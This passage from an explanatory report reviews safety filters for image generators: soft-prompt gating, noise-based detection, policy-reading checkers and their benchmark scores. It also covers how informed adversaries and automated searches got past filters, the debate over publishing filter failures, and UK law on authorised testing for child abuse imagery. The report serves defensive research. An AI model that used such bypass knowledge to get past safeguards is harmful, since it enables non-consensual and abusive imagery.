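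On harmless COCO captions, PromptSan's CLIP score was 30.70, within the range of the other defences (29.41 to 31.29). This average does not show how many harmless prompts the classifier altered.

### PromptSafe, a soft prompt with a gate

A soft prompt that the system adds to every request can also spoil harmless pictures. Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, used a gate to reduce this problem. The gate is a classifier that gives each prompt a toxicity score γ between 0 and 1, and the system multiplies the soft prompt v by this score:

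v′ = γ × v

A prompt with a score of 0.95 gets almost the full soft prompt, and one with a score of 0.05 gets almost none.

To train the soft prompt, the researchers had a language model rewrite unsafe prompts as safe descriptions of similar scenes, and kept 572 pairs. They then compared the predicted noise for each pair. Predicted noise is the denoising network's estimate of the noise in an unfinished picture. Because the estimate depends on the prompt, it also contains information about what the network is going to draw. Training reduces this loss:

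max(0, |ε_soft − ε_safe|² − |ε_soft − ε_unsafe|² + M)

Here ε_safe and ε_unsafe are the predicted noise for the safe and unsafe prompts, ε_soft is the predicted noise for the unsafe prompt with the soft prompt added, and M is a margin. Suppose ε_safe is 1, ε_unsafe is 4 and M is 1. If ε_soft is 3, the loss is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. If ε_soft is 2, the sum is 1 − 4 + 1 = −2, so the loss is 0. Training therefore moves ε_soft toward ε_safe. A second term penalises any change to the predicted noise for safe prompts.

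On sexual prompts, PromptSafe reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 72.64% to 1.99%. These percentages fit a test with 201 pictures, which would mean a fall from 146 unsafe pictures to 4. *PromptGuard*, an earlier soft prompt without a gate, also left 4. PromptSafe's lead was clearer on average across all four categories in the test, at 2.36% compared with 6.22%. However, the classifier used to evaluate these pictures had also helped to select the training pairs, so PromptSafe may have learned to pass this particular classifier.

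The gate did help preserve harmless pictures. PromptSafe's CLIP score on harmless captions was 26.30, close to the unprotected model's 26.56. When the researchers removed the gate in a separate test, the score fell from 26.34 to 22.55.

Each picture took 0.58 seconds to generate with or without PromptSafe, compared with more than 2 seconds for Safe Latent Diffusion. Differences in software probably explain part of that gap, because Safe Latent Diffusion's extra noise estimate should increase computation by only about half.

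A developer has to train a new soft prompt for a generator with a different text encoder. The soft prompt from Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked well on version 1.5, which has the same encoder, but less well on SDXL.

### Detection while the picture forms

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, used predicted noise to detect unsafe content. Their system generates a picture with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 50 steps. At step 5, a small neural network checks the predicted noise and stops generation if it detects unsafe content. A stopped request uses about a tenth of the usual denoising computation.

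The detector relies on the idea that an evasive prompt may look harmless to a text filter but must still lead the generator to draw something explicit, so the predicted noise should resemble the noise from an openly explicit prompt. In the researchers' test, the detector was right on 90.96% of ordinary prompts and 93.94% of evasive ones, an average of 92.45%.

However, the detector also blocked many harmless prompts. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the ordinary sexual prompts, it stopped 26% of the harmless ones. On a service with 100,000 requests, of which 1% broke the rules, it would stop 950 of the 1,000 violating requests and 25,740 harmless ones. Across all types of unsafe content and both kinds of prompt, the average false positive rate at 95% recall was 16.78%.

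Even these results may be too favourable, because all the unsafe prompts in the main test came from I2P and all the harmless ones were COCO captions. The detector may partly have learned to tell I2P's art prompts from COCO's photo captions. I2P's sexual prompts also often produce acceptable pictures, so a detector that flags 95% of them would probably block many harmless prompts. Adding harmless prompts from I2P's source, the Lexica gallery, would show how much of the accuracy comes from recognising style.

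The comparison with other filters has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues trained their detector on I2P and COCO and tested it on other prompts from the same two sources. The seven filters they compared it with were mostly ready-made products without this advantage.

### Multimodal models that read a written policy

Multimodal language models, which process text and images, can check a picture against written rules. OpenAI uses one in its safety stack. The detailed instructions given to the model in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) define separate labels for explicit pictures, suggestive pictures and suggestive cartoons, and include community guidelines that explain why the rules exist.

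Such rules differ between services. A medical website could allow nudity in anatomical pictures, while a children's service could prohibit all nudity. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checkers follow these differences. It combined 265 pictures with 28 policies to make 2,000 cases, and nearly every picture was allowed under some policies and prohibited under others.

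The main measure uses pairs of cases with the same picture but opposite correct answers. A checker gets credit for a pair only if it answers both cases correctly. A checker that blocked every picture would therefore get no pairs right, even though it would be right in about half the cases and have an F1 of about 67%.

| Checker | Accuracy | F1 | Pair score | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
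| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 19.6% | 1.6% | 0.28 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 39.8% | 18.8% | 1.07 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57.8% | 45.5% | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard, larger version | 78.1% | 76.9% | 72.1% | 0.16 s |
| People | 89.0% | 90.1% | not reported | not reported |

GPT-5.4 gave the wrong answer in almost a third of cases. The test is harder than ordinary moderation because the researchers chose pictures near the boundaries of the policies. It also covers seven kinds of risk, and many models did better on nudity than on privacy or trademarks. People disagreed with 11% of the test's answers. Some of those answers may be wrong, since software derived them from other models' descriptions of the pictures.

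Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard with pairs of policies that require opposite decisions about the same picture. Its accuracy was 86.3% on the kinds of policies it had seen in training and 69.9% on new ones. Gemini reached 78.3% on the new policies, but PolicyShiftGuard had the higher pair score. Training a model to reason at length before answering reduced its F1 and made it slower.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in tests with five policies, ranging from one that allowed everything to one that prohibited even a kiss. Models did better with conventional policies than with unusual ones, which suggests that their judgments depended partly on a fixed notion of what is unsafe. Under the strictest policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, had an F1 of 70%. Blocking every picture would have given about 74%,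 because 59% of them broke the rules. After training on the most permissive policy, the same model classified every picture as safe under all five.

A model that can read a policy isn't necessarily good at recognising sexual pictures either. Piao and colleagues report an F1 of 35.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the sexual pictures in *UnsafeBench*, far below the 78.5% of Stable Diffusion's 2022 checker. After they trained the model to describe unsafe pictures and then to apply policies, it reached 89.0%.

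Results for these checkers also vary between research teams. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 84% on *UnsafeBench* for the checker GuardReasoner-VL, while Song and colleagues report 48% and 39% for two sizes of the same checker. The teams may have given it different instructions or used different parts of the test set. A developer therefore can't rely on a published score without testing the checker with their own policy.

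Commercial moderation services also miss some harmful content. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's moderation system flagged an AI-made picture as sexual, it was right 98.2% of the time. But the study found significant limitations in current systems and treats the share of flagged pictures as a lower bound on the amount of harmful content.

### Testing against an informed adversary

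Most of these tests don't include an attacker who knows how the new filter works and can target its specific weaknesses. Testing with evasive prompts from earlier research mainly shows whether the new filter has the same weaknesses as the filters those prompts were made to defeat.

In the adversarial test by Zhang and colleagues, the search method that did best against the keyword list rarely got past the text classifier, but another method got past it more than half the time.

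Of the four methods that work on the prompt or during generation, only PromptSafe was tested against an informed adversary. In a version that normally produced 6.25% unsafe pictures, the share rose to 9.13% when the adversary targeted the soft prompt and to 11.00% when it targeted the gate. The attack on the gate also reduced the gate's accuracy on harmless requests from 93.0% to 81.5% and lowered their CLIP score.

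The increases Jing and colleagues report are modest, but a more persistent adversary might achieve larger ones. They are also not a direct measure of what a customer of a hosted service could achieve, because the simulated adversary could change numbers inside the system, while a customer can only change the prompt.

Yang and colleagues' detector was 93.94% accurate on evasive prompts, but this is weaker evidence of security because the prompts came from methods developed against other safeguards. An adversary who knew about the detector could look for prompts that also got past it, and the test did not measure how hard that would be. PromptSan's developers did not test it against an informed adversary either, so its low number of detections mainly applies to users who do not try to defeat it.

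The policy tests by Song and colleagues and Piao and colleagues measure whether a checker follows its instructions, so they don't answer this question for image checkers either. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* comes closer, because its researchers searched for pictures that such checkers miss.

An operator can keep a filter's details secret, which makes it more realistic, for a while, to assume that attackers don't know them. But users can learn from refusals, and researchers often publish their methods and code. A developer who adopts a published filter should assume that some users can study it.

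### Refusing, rewriting and blocking

How a filter responds to a suspicious request matters as well as its accuracy. It can refuse the prompt, rewrite it and generate a different picture, or block the picture during or after generation. The choice matters, for example, when a nurse asks for an illustration of a breast examination and the filter mistakes the request for pornography.

If the service refuses the prompt, the nurse finds out quickly and can reword it, explain the purpose or use another tool. The operator can also count refusals and review a sample to estimate the false positive rate. The main drawback is that the nurse gets no picture, even if most versions would have been acceptable.

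If the service rewrites the prompt, she gets a picture, but it may show a clothed patient or the wrong part of the body. She may notice the mistake without knowing that a filter caused it. In a medical leaflet, a subtly altered picture could be worse than none. These errors are also harder for the operator to find, because the system records a successful request. PromptSafe's gate misjudged 7% of harmless prompts. At that rate, 70 of every 1,000 harmless prompts would produce a picture that the soft prompt may have changed.

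Rewriting suits people who never wanted an explicit picture. Someone who asks for a portrait on a beach and would otherwise get a nude will probably be happy with a clothed figure. Refusing is safer when someone deliberately asks to undress a real person, since even an altered picture could humiliate that person.

A filter that runs after generation checks the picture itself, so the nurse's request can succeed if the result is acceptable. If the picture is blocked, she has waited without getting one and may not know what was wrong, though the same prompt might work on another attempt. Stopping at step 5 shortens the wait, but the filter then has to check a barely formed picture.

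An operator can combine the three responses. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes an image checker that assigns one of five safety labels instead of "safe" or "unsafe". With labels like these, a service could refuse clear violations and offer a safer version of borderline requests. It would be fairer to tell users about the change and let them decline it, so that the nurse would know why her illustration looked wrong.

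## Whether and how to publish filter failures

Researchers who find a weakness in a filter have to decide how much to publish. A detailed account helps developers repair the filter and warns people who rely on it, but it can also help someone make a fake nude of a colleague. "Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter" (2022) argued for openness, though Stable Diffusion's developers had reasons for keeping parts of the filter hidden.

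### The case for openness in 2022

Rando and colleagues based their argument on the computer security principle that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its parts, because an opponent may discover how it works. They traced this principle to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers.

They also argued that developers who build on a model need to know its filter's limits, such as the Stable Diffusion checker's failure to cover violence. Secrecy can also hide censorship. If someone added a political symbol to a hidden list of forbidden concepts, users would see that their pictures were blocked but not why.

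The researchers recommended that developers publish each filter's known failures and keep the list up to date, much as the software industry catalogues security flaws. They wanted every team with a popular model to have a security policy and a contact for reports. They also favoured releasing models in stages. Stability AI had given researchers early access, but the safety checker was added late, so they had little time to test it.

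The developers replied that they had hidden the concepts to spare users explicit material. Rando and colleagues considered this valid but thought the disadvantages outweighed it. A warning in front of the list would have served the same purpose, and the researchers used one for links to explicit pictures.

### What secrecy can protect

Published methods can also help abusers, which is a more serious objection than the developers' own. Kerckhoffs' principle does not fully answer it because the principle relies on a key that a cipher's users keep secret and can replace after a leak. A filter has no such key, so someone who knows its rules and thresholds has an advantage until the developer changes them.

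Secrecy can delay attackers for a while on a hosted service. It helps much less with an open-weight model, because the filter runs on the user's own computer. Hiding that filter's documentation mainly inconveniences honest developers, who are less likely than attackers to study the code.

After a failure is reported, a hosted service can change its filter for all customers at once, so researchers can wait to publish until the filter is repaired. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, so a published method may keep working on those copies indefinitely.

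The harm from publishing a way around a filter depends on the method. Users gain little from bypassing a filter they can already switch off, but more from a way to recover content that developers had suppressed in the weights. Publication can also expose websites that run an old open-weight model behind a filter and rarely update it.

Filter failures are harder to catalogue than ordinary software flaws. A programmer can often fix a flaw with one change, but a prompt that gets past a filter usually has many close variants, and blocking it may leave the others working. A public list of such prompts would also help abusers. A safer catalogue could give the type of content, the model version, the failure rate and the date of any repair, without the prompts.

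### White Circle's publication plans

White Circle, whose automated search got prohibited nudity from OpenAI and Google models, faced the same choice in 2026. According to Infobae, the company said it had told some AI laboratories about its results through shared contacts. This informal route suggests that the dedicated contacts Rando and colleagues had asked for were either missing or not the company's first choice.

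White Circle planned to present the full study at NeurIPS 2026, which Infobae dates to November, and to release the code for its search so that developers could repeat the tests and strengthen their safeguards. According to Watson, it also planned to share its findings with policymakers.

Releasing the code would let outsiders check White Circle's figures, which matters because the company sells security services. But it would also let anyone run the same search against a commercial generator. White Circle says the search needs only publicly available models and no advanced hardware. A skilled attacker could therefore probably build something similar without the code, so releasing it would mostly help less skilled attackers.

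White Circle could reduce this risk by giving the code to developers and vetted researchers first, and to the public only after the developers have had time to respond. The mandatory independent testing it wants could make public release less necessary, because the testing body could run the search on every major generator and publish the failure rates while keeping the code private.

### Publishing less than everything

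Researchers and companies already use several compromises. Rando and colleagues told both the Stable Diffusion team and the people who had added the model to Hugging Face's library about the failures, since either group could have changed the checker, but they also published some of their test prompts. OpenAI withholds more, publishing failure rates by category without the full set of test prompts. This makes the failures harder to copy, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how difficult the test was.

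As a compromise, a research team can share its prompts and pictures only with people who identify themselves and agree to conditions. Other teams can then repeat the work, although a single leak would defeat the restriction.

The best time to report a failure in an open-weight model is before release, when its developers can still change it. Black Forest Labs (2026) reports that it hired an outside company, Cinder, to test its FLUX.2 models before each of five open-weight releases. It says the tests informed its decision to release them.

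Some researchers avoid producing harmful material. Cretu and her colleagues used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, which can test whether a model has lost a concept but can't test a filter that looks for nudity. Cretu told Koltermann that researchers need better stand-ins that reflect what an abuser would try and still allow legal and ethical testing. AI Forensics studied demand using editing pages that could not make pictures, so it produced no harmful images.

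Testing can also harm the people who label the results. The *UnsafeBench* researchers had to look at thousands of unsafe pictures. A university ethics committee can ask whether a study needs so much exposure and how the team will protect its annotators, but a private company may have no such committee. The team can blur pictures until an annotator chooses to look, limit the hours, offer counselling and let people stop without penalty.

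### Why testers cannot check for sexual images of children

To test whether a generator will undress an adult, testers can use photographs of themselves or pictures of invented people, as JCNET's reporters did. In the United Kingdom, they cannot do the same for children, because the law also covers images of invented children.

Parliament extended the ban on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs" in 1994. In Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the lawyer Vicky Lankester explains that how a picture was made does not matter if it appears to be a photograph. A separate law covers drawings and other images that do not look like photographs. A tester who got past the filter would therefore have created an illegal image.

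The UK government acknowledged the problem in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). Companies that want to test their models for such images are legally blocked or face significant legal risk, so they can't find out when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked. The government says the same applies to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

Tests with adults don't fill this gap, because a company may have added special checks for children. Those checks could make its generator safer than the adult results suggest, but they could also have a weakness that no test with adults would reveal.

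### The United Kingdom's scheme for authorised testers

In November 2025 the UK government proposed a legal defence for approved testers. Ministers could authorise AI developers and child protection charities, according to its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, is a likely candidate. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that authorised testers could examine models before release, but that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

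Parliament included the proposal in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the relevant sections came into force on 29 June 2026. They allow the Secretary of State to create the defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve. The Secretary of State must then authorise each tester. Researchers can't rely on the new defence until these steps are complete, and the sections set no deadline for them.

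The regulations can set conditions for testers, charge them fees to cover the government's costs and make breaching those conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a minister's promise to the House of Lords of "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards". The government also said it would bring together experts to help design both protections against leaks and support for the researchers' wellbeing. Individual authorisations won't need Parliament's approval, so ministers can add testers quickly.

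The scheme permits testing but doesn't require it, although the IWF wants developers to test every new model thoroughly before release. The fees and conditions could also deter small university teams, which have done much of the public research on filters.

The act also affects what researchers can publish. Section 75, which was not yet in force in late August 2026, will extend an existing offence to cover possessing advice or guidance on creating sexual images of children, including AI-made ones. A paper that reports only failure rates would be unlikely to count as guidance, but step-by-step instructions for producing such images could. The testing defence can also cover this offence. It might protect an authorised tester who keeps such instructions, but not a member of the public who downloads them.

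### Evidence of repair and misuse

Researchers would have to compare published filter failures with similar unpublished ones to learn what effect publication has. In a hypothetical case, a company that runs a hosted generator learns of two equally effective ways to bypass its filter on the same day, and researchers publish one and keep the other secret.

| | Published method | Unpublished method |
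|---|---|---|
| Weekly attempts before | 100 | 100 |
| Weekly attempts after | 180 | 130 |
| Success rate before | 10% | 10% |
| Success rate after | 2% | 7% |
| Weekly successes before | 10 | 10 |
| Weekly successes after | 3.6 | 9.1 |

Attempts with the unpublished method rose by 30, so publication probably explains only 50 of the 80 additional attempts with the published one. Publication also seems to have led to a better repair, and successes fell by almost two thirds. If nobody could repair the model, the 180 attempts would produce 18 successes a week instead of 10. Publication could therefore reduce abuse of a hosted service but increase abuse of an open-weight model, even if people copied the method equally often in both cases.

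No public study appears to have made such a comparison, and the evidence about repair is discouraging. The Stable Diffusion checker's model card still doesn't name its concepts, although the audit did help El Khader and colleagues design a new filter. The newer OpenAI and Google models did worse in White Circle's tests than the older ones, but these companies may not have been among the laboratories White Circle told, or they may have heard too late to change the new models.

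The evidence about misuse is no better. Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025), a short newsletter item, reports that users of a Reddit forum traded ways around safeguards until Reddit banned it. If so, it would be hard to tell whether a particular abuser had learned a method from a research paper or from other users. Infobae also describes a Google study which found that abusers keep much of their material out of public view, in direct messages or private cloud storage.

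Counts of illegal images can't settle the question either. Between January and October 2025, the IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-made child sexual abuse material, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. But the number of AI-made images and videos it found fell from 6,459 to 5,560. Watson gives 6,310 images for the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025. That implies roughly 4,500 for 2025, fewer than the IWF had counted by October, perhaps because the earlier figure included videos. Even with a consistent series, it would be hard to separate any effect of published research from the effects of better models, more users and more thorough searching.

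Companies that run generators have more useful data. They could check their logs from before and after a method was published for attempts that resemble it, and report how long they took to fix the filter. Websites that host open-weight models could do the same, but nobody has logs from people who run a model at home.
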